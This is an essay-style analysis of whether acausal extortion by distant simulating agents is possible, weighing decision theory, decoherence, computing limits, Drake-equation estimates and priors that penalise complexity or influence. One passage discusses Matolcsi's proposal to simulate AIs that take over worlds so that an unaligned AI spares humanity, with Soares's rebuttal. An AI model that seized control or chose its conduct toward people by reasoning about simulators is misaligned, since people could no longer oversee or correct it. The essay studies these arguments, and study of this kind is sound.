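The default can be impossible to observe in the acausal case. Suppose a distant agent will run a million happy copies of the target if she does X, and none if she does not. If it would otherwise have run none, it is making her an offer. If it would otherwise have run them all, it is threatening to withhold them. She would do X in the first situation and refuse in the second, although her possible outcomes are the same in both.

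One commenter objects to Armstrong that nobody would take one box in Newcomb's problem when the payoffs are positive and two when they are negative, so it makes no sense to accept a promise of heaven and reject a threat of hell. Another says that eternal bliss and eternal torment would both outweigh every other consideration and should be treated the same way. But a policy theorist can agree that the sign of the payoff is irrelevant and ask instead whether she would be better off if the other agent were certain that she would never respond. The blackmailer's target would be better off because the blackmailer would leave him alone, while the traveller in the desert would be worse off because the driver would leave without him. This test gives Armstrong's answers about heaven and hell without a special rule for bad outcomes.

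The test still depends on what the other agent would have done otherwise. In most acausal threats this is fairly clear, since an alien with no interest in the target's behaviour would have no reason to make copies of her suffer. The lack of a clear baseline is a bigger problem for a general policy that must cover withheld benefits as well as threatened suffering, and for AIs that may start wars over what counts as bullying.

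### Whether an extorter has a reason to punish

An argument common on LessWrong builds on Yudkowsky's point that an extorter would rather bluff, and is meant to work without a policy of refusal. A human target cannot check whether a distant extorter punishes anyone, so her beliefs about it would be the same if it were bluffing. The extorter therefore has no reason to punish her, and once she sees this, she has no reason to comply.

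The argument becomes stronger as the extorter becomes more intelligent, since a superintelligence would know exactly how little its target could discern. Soares reportedly answered with a flat yes when asked whether a superintelligence could put the chance that punishing someone was worthwhile below one in 10²⁴. Even so small a probability would not rule out compliance if the threatened harm were more than 10²⁴ times as bad as complying. Excluding harms of that size would require a separate argument, such as that larger punishments take more resources.

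The argument also relies on the target's ignorance, so it doesn't apply to two AIs that can read each other's source code. Even a human may not need a detailed model of the extorter, just as someone who can do a sum herself can predict what a calculator will display without knowing its circuits. If a target could work out from general principles that a certain type of agent carries out its threats, her belief would depend on whether such agents really do so. Nobody has shown that general principles are enough to work this out, but the argument assumes that they aren't.

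This view fails most clearly when many extorters reason alike. If they all bluff, targets who understand their situation will stop complying. Each extorter would prefer to save its own resources while the others punish refusers and keep the threat credible. Extorters who follow causal decision theory would therefore all bluff, but those who follow functional decision theory would recognise that if one of them bluffs, they all do. They have a reason to punish if their shared policy persuades enough targets to comply, and the condition is again that f × G exceeds (1 − f) × C + S. Targets who comply because they cannot rule out punishment raise f, which makes punishment more likely to be worthwhile.

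## The view that physics constrains which agents can exist

A target who relies on refusal has to guess how an unknown extorter forms its commitments. She could instead start from the fact that the extorter must be physical. Unlike Pascal's God, who knows everyone's heart and can give an infinite reward, an alien with a superintelligence has limited energy, learns only from signals that reach it, and exists only if some chain of events produced it. If these limits make a working threat impossible, or improbable enough, the target can reject it without settling what is wrong with Pascal's wager.

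### A physicist's forum comment

The most direct statement of this view is a forum comment by Parabalt, a self-described physicist. He was replying to *is acausal extortion possible*, the question that contains the scenario of the alien in another quantum branch. The comment is a few paragraphs long, cites no sources and contains no physics calculations.

Parabalt argues that the alien could find out about a susceptible person only by decoding faint traces of her branch, which would take more computing power than physics allows. Since the alien could not know what her experience is like, he argues, it could not simulate her punishment. He also claims that the case differs from Pascal's because extorting AIs "sit within reality", which constrains whether they can exist. He concludes, "By the laws of physics, you can not be extorted." His fallback argument relies on ignorance instead of physics,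 since it holds that nobody could work out the ratio of hostile to friendly aliens anyway.

An embedded agent is one that is part of the physical world it reasons about and subject to that world's laws and limits. Parabalt doesn't specify which limits matter, apart from the difficulty of seeing into another branch. A fuller version of his argument can add that the extorter has to guess which people to copy, has finite computation, and needs a history that could have produced it.

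### Seeing into another branch

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. Physicists can tell that a particle is in two states at once because the states interfere, for example by producing a pattern of bright and dark fringes. If the alien's world and the target's are two parts of one quantum state, the alien and the target could detect each other's worlds only through interference.

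Decoherence is the process that makes this trace disappear. Suppose a system can be in state S₁ or S₂, and its surroundings end up in state E₁ or E₂ accordingly. The combined state is

c₁S₁E₁ + c₂S₂E₂

where c₁ and c₂ fix how much each part contributes. In any measurement of the system alone, the size of the interference depends on the overlap between E₁ and E₂, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are completely distinct. The surroundings have so many parts that, as *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* (2023) explains, the overlap very quickly becomes tiny.

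*Macroscopic Superposition States in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2020) puts the overlap at about e⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of independently varying parts. For example, if a million air molecules are involved and the two states of each molecule have an overlap of 0.99, the total overlap is 0.99 to the power of a million, or about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵. Everyday objects disturb far more than a million molecules, so for practical purposes an observer in one branch can ignore the other.

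Parabalt's premise therefore has good support, although computing power is not the main obstacle. *The Quantum Many-Worlds Interpretation, Simply Told* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a lack of control. To detect the other branch, an experimenter would have to control a large object and everything it has become entangled with.

Neither obstacle makes contact strictly impossible. *Decoherence and definite outcomes* (2012) discusses the objection that, in theory, observable interference should occasionally reappear. *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches* (Violaris, 2026) describes a way to send a message between branches without changing standard quantum theory. A person in a superposition writes a message in one branch. An outside experimenter with complete quantum control over that person reverses the process that led to the writing, swaps the branches and runs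 the process forward again. The person's counterpart in the other branch then receives the message.

The alien could not use this method on a stranger, because it would need the same control the experimenter has over the target and everything entangled with her. An agent with that much control would be in causal contact with her, so its threat would be an ordinary causal one.

Parabalt's argument fails at a later step, where he infers that an alien that can't observe the target can't copy her. In the scenario, the alien has its superintelligence simulate other branches and finds her in one of the simulations, without ever observing her. An extorter with enough computing power could simulate possible people without checking whether they exist. If one of them happened to have exactly the target's experience, that person would be a copy of her, regardless of how the extorter came to simulate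 them.

### Guessing which person to copy

An extorter that can't observe anyone has to guess which people are real. The resources this guessing would take came up in a debate about a friendlier use of simulations. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity ever controls a safe superintelligence, it should simulate many young AIs taking over worlds like ours. Each AI that left its humans alive and free would receive ten real planets. An AI that had taken over the real world couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation, so it would have a reason to spare people. Matolcsi deliberately makes this an offer and not a threat, but his future humans, like an extorter, would be trying to influence agents they can't observe.

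Nate Soares, whose arguments Matolcsi was answering, replied in the comments that distant helpers would struggle to identify whom to help. He measured the difficulty in bits, each of which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If k questions about the target remain unanswered, there are 2ᵏ equally likely candidates. An agent that divides its budget equally among them can spend only

budget / 2ᵏ

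on each. Every unresolved bit halves that amount. Ten bits leave 1,024 candidates, and 100 bits leave about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A hundred bits is not much information, since a string of about 21 random letters contains as much.

Soares compares the problem to a gas that started in the corner of a chamber and has since spread through it. Anyone can generate a plausible arrangement of the particles, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards, as the real one would. Starting the simulation ten minutes earlier hardly helps, because the gas had already nearly filled the chamber by then. Similarly, a distant agent can easily invent a plausible person, but to narrow its guesses to people whom physics produced, it might have to simulate much of the multiverse from the big bang onwards.

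If Soares is right, the argument from copies becomes much weaker. In the earlier example, an extorter with a prior probability of 10⁻⁹ ran 10¹² copies of the target, and under self-indication the target's credence that she was one of them was 0.999. Suppose the extorter runs the same number of simulations but can't determine 100 bits of information about her. The expected number of simulations that match her is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹, and her credence falls to about 10⁻²⁷.

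Even a few unresolved bits can matter when rival extorters' threats nearly cancel. In the example with two rivals, complying reduced the expected harm by 100 units and meant giving up 1 unit. If seven unresolved bits forced each extorter to divide its punishment among 128 candidates, complying would reduce the expected harm by only about 0.8 units, so refusing would be the better choice.

#### Whether the copies have to match

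Matolcsi doesn't think the simulations have to match any real agent. He imagines only two AIs, one real and one in a simulation run by aliens. One wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews, and their worlds are different. God tells both AIs that the simulated one will get ten real planets if it gives up a planet, while the real one would get nothing for giving one up. Neither knows which it is, so Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet, even though the aliens never copied the real AI.

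An extorter could use the same method. It could simulate many people who are roughly like its targets and punish those who refuse. A real person who couldn't tell her position from theirs might then have a reason to comply, even if no simulated person shared her exact experience.

Soares answers that God does too much of the work by announcing that there are only two AIs. Without that announcement, an AI has to compare two hypotheses about why it observes what it does. If p is the probability that physics produced its world directly, the probability that it is in a simulation is roughly

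p × 2⁻ᵏ

because the simulators would have had to pick its world out of 2ᵏ candidates. It should therefore think that it is real unless they run something like 2ᵏ simulations.

Matolcsi replies that the AI is no better than the simulators at predicting which worlds physics produces, so the factor of 2⁻ᵏ applies whether or not the AI is in a simulation, and it cancels. Suppose half of all civilisations build a safe AI, and each of those runs two simulations of a civilisation that failed. There are then two simulated failures for every real one, so an AI that has just taken over a world has a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation. Learning the strength of gravity on its planet, or how many eyes its makers have, doesn't change that chance, because each fact is equally surprising under both hypotheses.

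Soares and Matolcsi disagree about whether a reasoner can assume that physics really produced its history. Soares thinks it can, because otherwise it would have to take seriously the possibility that it is a chance arrangement of particles with no orderly past. He admits that this assumption is inelegant. No mind that fits inside the universe can run the calculation that would confirm it, and he knows of no satisfactory theory of how such a mind should reason. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that independent judges would agree with him, and Soares was willing to take the bet.

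Matolcsi's argument is less useful to an extorter than to the future humans in his plan, even if he is right about the probabilities. An AI that had taken over the Earth could guess that humanity's descendants might be simulating it and would want it to spare people. Matolcsi accepts that his plan would fail if too many possible simulators had different goals, though he thinks this unlikely in the AI's case. He is less confident about our own case, where he thinks we are probably in a simulation but has no clear idea what the simulators would want from us. He tentatively concludes that the belief shouldn't change how we act.

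### How much computation an extorter could have

An extorter that solved the guessing problem would still have limited computation. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process no more than about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a similar maximum of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. These limits apply to any possible computer, and real machines fall far short of them.

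Bostrom estimated in 2003 that simulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and that a computer with the mass of a planet, built using designs already proposed, could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. Even at the higher estimate, such a computer could simulate about 10²⁵ brains at once.

Lloyd calculated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the big bang. Eighty years of life at 10¹⁷ operations a second takes about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so 10¹²⁰ operations would be enough for about 4 × 10⁹³ lives.

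| Extorter's resources | Most copies it could run | Unresolved bits that leave less than one copy per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A computer with the mass of a planet | 10²⁵ at once | 84 |
| The observable universe since the big bang | 4 × 10⁹³ lifetimes | 311 |

An extorter subject to these limits couldn't carry out the threat in Pascal's mugging, since 3↑↑↑↑3 people would not fit into any such universe. Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that Pascal's wager doesn't need an infinite reward. Its audience is finite, so some member of it has the smallest positive credence in God, and a large enough finite reward will outweigh even that. A physical extorter can't keep raising the stakes in this way, so its threats won't sway anyone whose credence in it is low enough.

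This limit also avoids the main drawback of a limit on how bad a harm can be, which led to strange preferences between long and very long lives of misery. A target who relies on the physical limit can hold that every additional life of suffering is as bad as the last, and claim only that the number of such lives is limited.

But the limit is far too high to protect her on its own. Suppose she counts a simulated lifetime of suffering as 1,000 times as bad as complying, and cares about every copy. If an extorter had all the computing power of the observable universe, its threat would outweigh the harm of complying unless her credence in the threat were below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹⁷, and nobody can justify a credence that low.

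She also might not know which limits apply. The alien in another quantum branch obeys the same physical laws as she does, since the branches are parts of one quantum state. But if she is a simulated copy, she has only observed the simulation. Matolcsi notes that the world outside could have different physics and other forms of computation, and that simulators could make the simulated universe look much smaller than the real one. If she assigns even a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance to an extorter with unlimited computation, the stakes are again unlimited, as they were with the mugger.

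### A history that could have produced an extorter

Theologians do not usually ask what produced God, but an alien civilisation needs a planet on which life began, evolved intelligence and survived long enough to build computers. Scientists can study how often this happens, so the constraint leads to numerical estimates for alien civilisations.

The usual starting point is the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of detectable civilisations in our galaxy:

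N = R × fₚ × nₑ × fₗ × fᵢ × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fₚ is the fraction with planets, and nₑ is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, the fraction of those on which intelligence develops, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that others could detect. L is how many years a detectable civilisation lasts. Many people who fill in their best guesses get a large N and then wonder why nobody has seen any aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

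In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from treating guesses as certainties. In their simplified example, the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor has its average value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If the factors instead vary over their full range, the probability of an empty galaxy is more than 21 percent, because a few low values make civilisations extremely rare.

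The real uncertainty is much greater, because life might begin on nearly every suitable planet or on almost none. Sandberg and colleagues represent this with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. They then revise the result to account for different kinds of evidence that nobody else is out there.

| Evidence taken into account | Average number of civilisations in the galaxy | Credence that we are alone in the galaxy | Credence that we are alone in the observable universe |
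|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 million | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisations at 1,000 stars | 2.5 million | 53% | 39% |
| None within about 59 light years | 78,000 | 57% | 42% |
| None using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 19 million | 66% | 54% |
| None has settled our part of the galaxy | 0.072 | 99.6% | 85% |

The averages matter because a target who maximises expected value needs to know the expected number of extorters. Before any evidence, that number can be enormous even if there is probably nobody else in the galaxy, because a small chance of a crowded galaxy raises the average. Seeing no settlers nearly eliminates this chance, while failing to detect signals reduces it much less. The last row also depends on the assumption that civilisations would spread if they could.

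Even the strongest evidence in the table covers only places astronomers can observe. If there were one civilisation for every 10¹⁵ galaxies, we would very likely be alone in the observable universe, but a universe with 10²⁰ galaxies would still contain about 100,000 civilisations. Nobody knows how many galaxies lie beyond the horizon. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that other civilisations are probably extremely far away and quite possibly out of reach forever. An acausal extorter would have to be out of reach in this way, because one close enough to detect might be able to send a message, and its threat could then be an ordinary one.

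The need for a history also affects which agents exist, and this may help the extorter. The many-gods objection is strongest for gods that have no history, because nothing limits what they might want. Civilisations that evolved have all had to survive and gather resources, so their goals are unlikely to be spread evenly across all imaginable goals. People who say that extorters would share certain goals need this unevenness. Someone who stresses that extorters are physical therefore can't also assume that their demands cancel exactly. Parabalt rejects this kind of assumption about aliens, calling the claim that hostile, friendly and neutral ones are equally likely an illogical guess.

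### How the probability of a god differs

Some philosophers assign God's existence a probability of zero, which defeats Pascal's wager because zero times infinity counts as zero in this calculation. Their critics appeal to regularity, the principle that only impossible things should have a probability of zero. Even if God's existence is necessary or impossible, as many philosophers of religion think, people may not be able to tell which. Hájek and Jackson compare this to Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers that is either necessarily true or necessarily false, though nobody should yet be certain which.

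Regularity, the principle that every possible event has a nonzero probability, has exceptions. A radium atom could decay at exactly noon, but the probability of this is zero because noon is one of uncountably many instants at which it could decay. An alien extorter is hard to treat as a similar exception. If simulated minds are possible, no known law rules out a civilisation that uses them for extortion, and the existence of such a civilisation is not a single point among uncountably many.

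Another option is an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Whether it cancels an infinite reward depends on the sizes of both. It would always cancel a finite harm, so a target who assigned an infinitesimal probability to a physical extorter could ignore the threat. One suggested reason for assigning God such a probability is that probability has to be divided among infinitely many possible deities. But a limited region with limited energy has only finitely many distinguishable states, so only finitely many extorters could exist there, and each could have an ordinary positive probability, however small.

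A third group thinks that no exact probability is appropriate. Hájek argues that the wager fails if someone may reasonably assign God's existence a range of probabilities that includes zero. The philosopher Susanna Rinard answers that regularity excludes such a range if God might or might not have existed. Few philosophers of religion think this is true of God, which limits her answer. But it is plainly true of an alien civilisation, so her answer works better against a target who wants to include zero in the range.

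The probability might also be undefined. In one religious tradition, God is beyond all human description, and assigning a probability to his existence would be like assigning one to the toss of a coin about which nobody knows anything. Pascal's wager then fails, because an infinite expected value is neither larger nor smaller than an undefined one. An alien engineer with a computer is not beyond description. The target of its threat may still have too little evidence to assign a probability to its existence, but the engineer's nature doesn't rule one out.

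Being physical therefore limits what an extorter can do, but it also removes several reasons for assigning zero probability to its existence. Logic and evidence constrain gods too, which weakens Parabalt's contrast between gods and extorters. A god with contradictory properties can't exist, and Parabalt argues that any god who was likely to exist would have left evidence, of which he finds none. Religious doctrine adds further constraints. Pascal wrote that God's justice towards the outcast is less vast than his mercy towards the elect, and Hájek and Jackson take this as a reason to think that Pascal did not regard damnation as infinitely bad.

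The main difference between logically possible and physically possible beings is how much power they could have. A god who can create any number of people is logically possible because the idea contains no contradiction, but the known laws of physics limit the power of any extorter subject to them.

### Whether the laws of physics rule out extortion

Parabalt's conclusion that nobody can be extorted doesn't follow from these premises, because they don't reduce the probability of a working threat to zero. Decoherence prevents an extorter from observing a target in another branch, but the extorter can still guess. If copies have to match the target, unresolved bits reduce the computation the extorter can devote to her, and the limits on computation cap its total. The Fermi calculation lowers the probability of nearby civilisations but doesn't rule out distant ones.

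Together, the constraints support a weaker claim. As before, q is the target's credence that the extorter exists, and e is how much more likely it is to punish her if she refuses. If it can run B copies in total, has k unresolved bits, and inflicts a harm of s on each copy, refusing adds an expected loss of at most

q × e × (B / 2ᵏ) × s

Complying can be worthwhile only if this is larger than its cost, c.

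A rough bound can be enough to use this formula. Suppose q is one in a billion, e is 1, the extorter has a planet-sized computer that can run 10²⁵ copies, and the harm to each copy is 1,000 times as bad as complying. If the extorter knows exactly whom to copy, refusing adds an expected loss of 10¹⁹ × c. If 64 bits are unresolved, it adds only about half of c. A target who was sure that at least 64 bits would remain unresolved could therefore refuse without knowing the exact number.

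But an uncertain constraint gives her little protection when the stakes are this high, and she can't be sure of this one because Matolcsi may be right that the copies don't have to match. If she gives his view a probability of only 1 percent, and the threat would have its full force in that case, the expected loss is still 10¹⁷ × c. To bring it below c, she would have to give his view a probability of less than one in 10¹⁹, and nobody could justify anything near that much confidence in an unsettled dispute about how to reason.

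These figures are for a single extorter. A second extorter that punished compliance would face the same limits on what it could observe and compute, and the target would have to subtract its threat from the first one's. If both extorters have the same resources and the same difficulty identifying the target, the physical constraints reduce both threats by the same factor. This can make the difference between the threats too small to matter, but the target can't use the constraints to tell which extorter is more probable.

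## How to assign a probability to an agent no one has observed

Physical limits cap what an extorter can do, but the target still needs a value for q, her credence that one exists. She also needs a credence in each of its rivals, since her choice depends on how those credences compare with q. All of these have to come from her prior, which she could set by penalising complicated hypotheses, by penalising hypotheses that give her enormous influence, or by giving each possibility equal probability. She could also decline to give a number.

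### Penalising complicated hypotheses

Under the complexity prior, a hypothesis's probability halves for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that specifies it. Suppose two hypotheses about distant aliens are identical except that one adds 40 bits of detail about what the aliens want, which is about as much information as eight or nine random letters. The longer hypothesis is then 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times less probable.

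Ordinary evidence can overcome a very low prior. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that anyone who tosses a coin 20 times and writes down the results ends up believing something that had a prior probability of about one in a million. He also warns against judging a hypothesis's complexity by how it sounds in English. A program that simulated Thor's mind would be much longer than one that solved the equations of electromagnetism, even though Thor sounds like the simpler explanation of lightning.

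The complexity prior counts against gods more than against physical extorters. A program for Thor has to specify his mind, but one for the laws of physics and the early universe generates civilisations without listing them, so an extorter among them adds nothing to the program's length. The target is then uncertain about what the laws of physics produce, and the complexity prior doesn't help her with that.

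As in the mugging, the rule fails mainly because an enormous harm can have a short description. Changing "10¹² copies" to "10²⁴ copies" alters two digits, which takes at most about seven bits. The probability falls by a factor of 128 while the stakes rise by a factor of 10¹², so the expected harm grows by a factor of almost eight billion.

Yudkowsky thinks the complexity prior can handle a mugger who offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, because 332 bits of complexity offset that number and a being from outside our universe might well take more than 332 bits to describe. But to offset an offer of a googolplex lives (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), the description would have to be more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits long, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. When stakes can grow this fast, the sum of probability times utility over all hypotheses does not converge to a finite value.

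The earlier maximum for an extorter bound by the known laws of physics was about 4 × 10⁹³ simulated lifetimes, and 311 bits of complexity would offset that number. But nobody has counted the bits, and there may be far fewer than 311 if the laws of physics generate extorters anyway.

The complexity prior is also a poor way to compare rival extorters, because the length of a program depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. "Punish refusal" might be one bit shorter than "punish compliance" in one language and one bit longer in another, and being one bit shorter doubles a program's probability. In the earlier example, each extorter threatened 10¹⁵ units of harm, and the less probable one had a probability of 10⁻¹². If the other were twice as probable, complying would be worth 1,000 units in the first language, and refusing would be worth 1,000 units in the second.

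### Penalising influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalising influence, because few people can ever be in a unique position to affect many others. In Yudkowsky's rough count, if at most ten people can share sole responsibility for an event, and at most ten such events can decide a person's fate, then someone picked at random has at most a 100/N chance of deciding the fates of N people.

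Leaving out the factor of 100, the expected number of people affected is

(1/N) × N = 1

for any N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

This leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. Yudkowsky imagines someone who assigns a probability of exactly 1/N to the mugger's offer to save N lives for five dollars. Five dollars then saves one life on average, which is already a bargain. The person haggles the mugger down to a penny for N/500 lives, which he considers 500 times as probable, so the penny also saves one life on average, and he pays it. The expected number of lives saved, summed over every possible value of N, is also still infinite, because each value adds one more expected life. Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties.

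The table shows how much refusing would add to the target's expected loss, as a multiple of c, the loss from complying. The calculation assumes that the extorter would certainly carry out its threat, that each copy's suffering is 1,000 times as bad as complying, and that the extorter takes 40 extra bits to describe. It leaves out the few bits needed to write down a larger number of copies.

| Copies threatened | Complexity penalty only | Leverage penalty only | Both penalties |
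|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | about 10³ | 10³ | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 10²⁴ | about 10¹⁵ | 10³ | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁹³ | about 10⁸⁴ | 10³ | about 10⁻⁹ |

Refusing is better only when the figure is below 1, so here the target needs both penalties.

### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky's "Pascal's Muggle", named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, is a person whose prior for magic is so small that no evidence could convince him it exists.

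The mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the Muggle says the chance of his having so much influence is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then opens a gap in the sky, and people in the next street scream. The Muggle still refuses. He would need around 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to overcome his prior, and no human brain could take in that much, so it would always be more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake the whole experience than that the offer was real.

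A few days later, a colleague at his physics institute shows him some simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. He calculates that if they are correct, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves, so they would have enormous influence. The penalty he adopted to avoid paying a mugger applies to this influence too, so he has to conclude that the equations are wrong, even though they are simple and fit the data.

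The penalty causes no such trouble in a universe the size of ours. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have ever lived. He puts the prior probability of being in their position at around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that, and human eyes send the brain around a megabit a second. Hardly any of those 10⁸⁰ centuries would look like life on Earth, so a person can learn that she is an early human by looking around. She can overcome the penalty as long as her experiences are at least as rare as the influence she thinks she has.

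It also allows people to respond sensibly to some evidence that can't convince them. Suppose the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N, and the expected number of lives saved is

(10⁹/N) × N = 10⁹

The Muggle should now pay. His decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number of lives the mugger names.

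Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, because the Muggle hands over the money while insisting that it is almost certainly useless. If Yudkowsky saw the sky open, he would conclude that his prior had been too small and set a new one. The mugger replies that Yudkowsky should then raise his probability now, since he can already imagine seeing the evidence. Yudkowsky refuses. He admits that this is incoherent, but thinks it is acceptable for a mind with limited computing power, which cannot foresee everything its assumptions imply. He described the combined penalty as his best idea at the time and the problem as wide open.

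The target of an acausal threat will never see the threatening agent demonstrate its power, so she does not have to worry about ignoring such evidence. But she might learn that simulated minds take less computation to run than anyone thought, or that civilisations are more common. If such a discovery made extorters a thousand times more probable, the figure in the last column of the table would rise from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, and she could still refuse.

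### Whether the penalty covers copies

These figures assume that the leverage penalty applies to copies. Hanson's reason for the penalty is that few people can decide the fates of many, but an acausal extorter threatens copies of the person who is choosing. If it punishes each copy for her own refusal, a world with 10¹² victims also has 10¹² people choosing, and each decides only her own fate. The penalty would then not apply, because nobody has unusual influence.

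The extorter might instead punish all the copies for what the original does, so that the original decides the fates of 10¹² others. But the copies have the same experience as the original until the punishment starts, so a person facing the choice has only about one chance in 10¹² of being the original. Her chance of having so much influence is therefore already as small as the penalty requires, so the extorter's world can be as probable as before.

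The leverage penalty therefore doesn't lower q when the victims are copies. If the complexity penalty sets q at 10⁻¹² and the target cares only about her own experience, her expected loss from refusing depends on whether she treats the number of copies as evidence. Under self-sampling she does not, and refusing adds about 10⁻⁹ × c to her expected loss, the same as when both penalties apply. Under self-indication she does, and with 10¹² copies her credence that she is a copy is about one half, so refusing adds about 500 × c. As the number of copies grows, the added loss approaches 1,000 × c.

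Yudkowsky tentatively describes a picture that would prevent this. Each possible world has a fixed weight that depends on how simple its program is, and everything in the world shares that weight. Adding copies then makes each copy's share smaller, and the copies together never get more than the world's weight. He calls this weight "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name to remind himself that he is confused about it. A target who relied on this picture would need an independent reason to believe it.

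The penalty also seems not to apply to a very long punishment of one person, because only one person is affected. It would apply if it counted hours of life instead of people. Eighty years contain about 700,000 hours, so an hour that decided all the rest would have a prior probability of about one in 700,000. But the person can easily tell an hour of making up her mind from an hour of punishment, and that experience overcomes the penalty, just as looking around the room does for an early human.

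### Counting possibilities equally

Parabalt uses a much simpler rule when he discusses Pascal's wager, treating every possibility as equally likely. There could be gods who reward people whatever they decide about the wager, gods who torture them whatever they decide, or no god at all. Under this rule, the chance of a good or neutral outcome is 2/3.

This figure depends on how he divides the possibilities. Someone else could split the harmful gods into the angry and the merely cruel, and give all four classes the same probability.

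| How the possibilities are divided | Classes | Harmful classes | Chance of a good or neutral outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, no god, torture | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Torture split in two | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Torture split into ten | 12 | 10 | 1/6 |
| No god split into ten | 12 | 1 | 11/12 |

Every row describes the same possibilities, so the differences come only from the choice of classes.

A proportion of an infinite collection depends on the order of counting, so it would not help Parabalt to answer that he is counting individual gods and that there are infinitely many of each kind. If a list keeps repeating one rewarding god, one godless reality and one torturing god, two thirds of its entries are good or neutral after every complete round. If it instead puts two torturing gods after each good or neutral possibility, the proportion is one third, even though both lists are endless and include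 every god.

Elga's Indifference principle avoids this problem when there are finitely many copies, because there is a fact about how many people in a single world share a given experience. No such fact determines how many kinds of god are possible.

Parabalt's objection to counting kinds of alien equally also applies to his figure of 2/3 for gods. But he soon stops relying on that figure. He finds no evidence of any god, so he concludes that the neutral case is by far the most probable, and that argument doesn't require counting the cases equally.

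The 2/3 figure also doesn't help anyone decide what to do. All of Parabalt's gods ignore the person's decision about the wager, so they add the same amount to the expected value of each option. Someone could use the figure to decide how worried to be, but a target deciding whether to comply needs to know how many agents would punish refusal and how many would punish compliance.

### Declining to give a number

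If none of these rules is convincing, the target could refuse to assign an exact probability to the extorter's existence. Weatherson represented such uncertainty by a range, an approach others call imprecise credences. The target has a set of probability functions, and her evidence doesn't favour any one of them.

Take the earlier pair of extorters again, each threatening 10¹⁵ units of harm, with a cost of 1 unit for complying. Suppose she now thinks that each extorter's probability could be anything from 0 to 10⁻¹². The expected benefit of complying,

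(p₁ − p₂) × 10¹⁵ − 1

could then be anything from −1,001 to 999 units. Her choice depends on which rule she adds for dealing with the range.

| Rule | What it implies here |
|---|---|
| Any option is permissible if it is best on at least one probability in the range | She may comply or refuse |
| Choose the option with the least bad worst case | Refuse, because the worst cases are 1,000 for refusing and 1,001 for complying |
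| Carry on as before unless a change is better on every probability in the range | Refuse |

The second rule is sensitive to the exact ends of her range. If the highest probability she allowed for extorter 1 were 1.1 × 10⁻¹², the worst case for refusing would be 1,100 units, and she would have to comply under the rule. She therefore has to justify the exact ends of the range, even though she gave a range because she couldn't justify an exact probability.

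The permissive rule has a different problem. She doesn't know what an extorter wants, so almost anything she does might count as obeying one or defying another. If she gives every such possibility a range like this, going for a walk could be worth anywhere from minus 1,000 to plus 1,000 units, so the ordinary reasons for or against the walk no longer matter and the rule permits everything. To avoid this, she needs a way to decide which remote possibilities to leave out.

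#### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of being clueless about an act's effects. Helping a stranger across the road slightly delays traffic, which may change who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children could become a tyrant. But not helping could also lead to a tyrant's birth, and there is no reason to think either choice is more likely to produce one. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She thinks equal credence is reasonable in such cases, so the unknown effects cancel out and the decision depends on the known benefit to the stranger.

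Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Giving money for bed nets saves children from malaria and may also affect population growth, the economy and politics for generations. There are arguments both that these later effects are good and that they are bad. The arguments on each side differ too much for symmetry to justify equal credence. Imprecise credences are a natural way to represent this state of mind.

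A target who knows only that some alien might want some unspecified X faces simple cluelessness. For any act she considers, an alien that wants her to do it is no more probable than one that wants the opposite. These possibilities cancel out, and she should refuse because complying would otherwise leave her worse off.

*Is Acausal Extortion Possible?* contains an argument from shared goals that a defender of acausal threats can use to move the threatened person from simple to complex cluelessness. The argument gives her a reason to think that an extorter is more likely to want some acts than others, but the rivalry between possible AIs and the case for refusal count on the other side. After considering these arguments, she can't claim that the two sides are symmetrical, but she has no way to measure how strong either one is.

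#### Whether ignorance is a reason to refuse

Parabalt concludes that the only logical response is to "not act on scenarios of absolute ignorance". This follows if the target's cluelessness is simple, but requires a further rule if it is complex.

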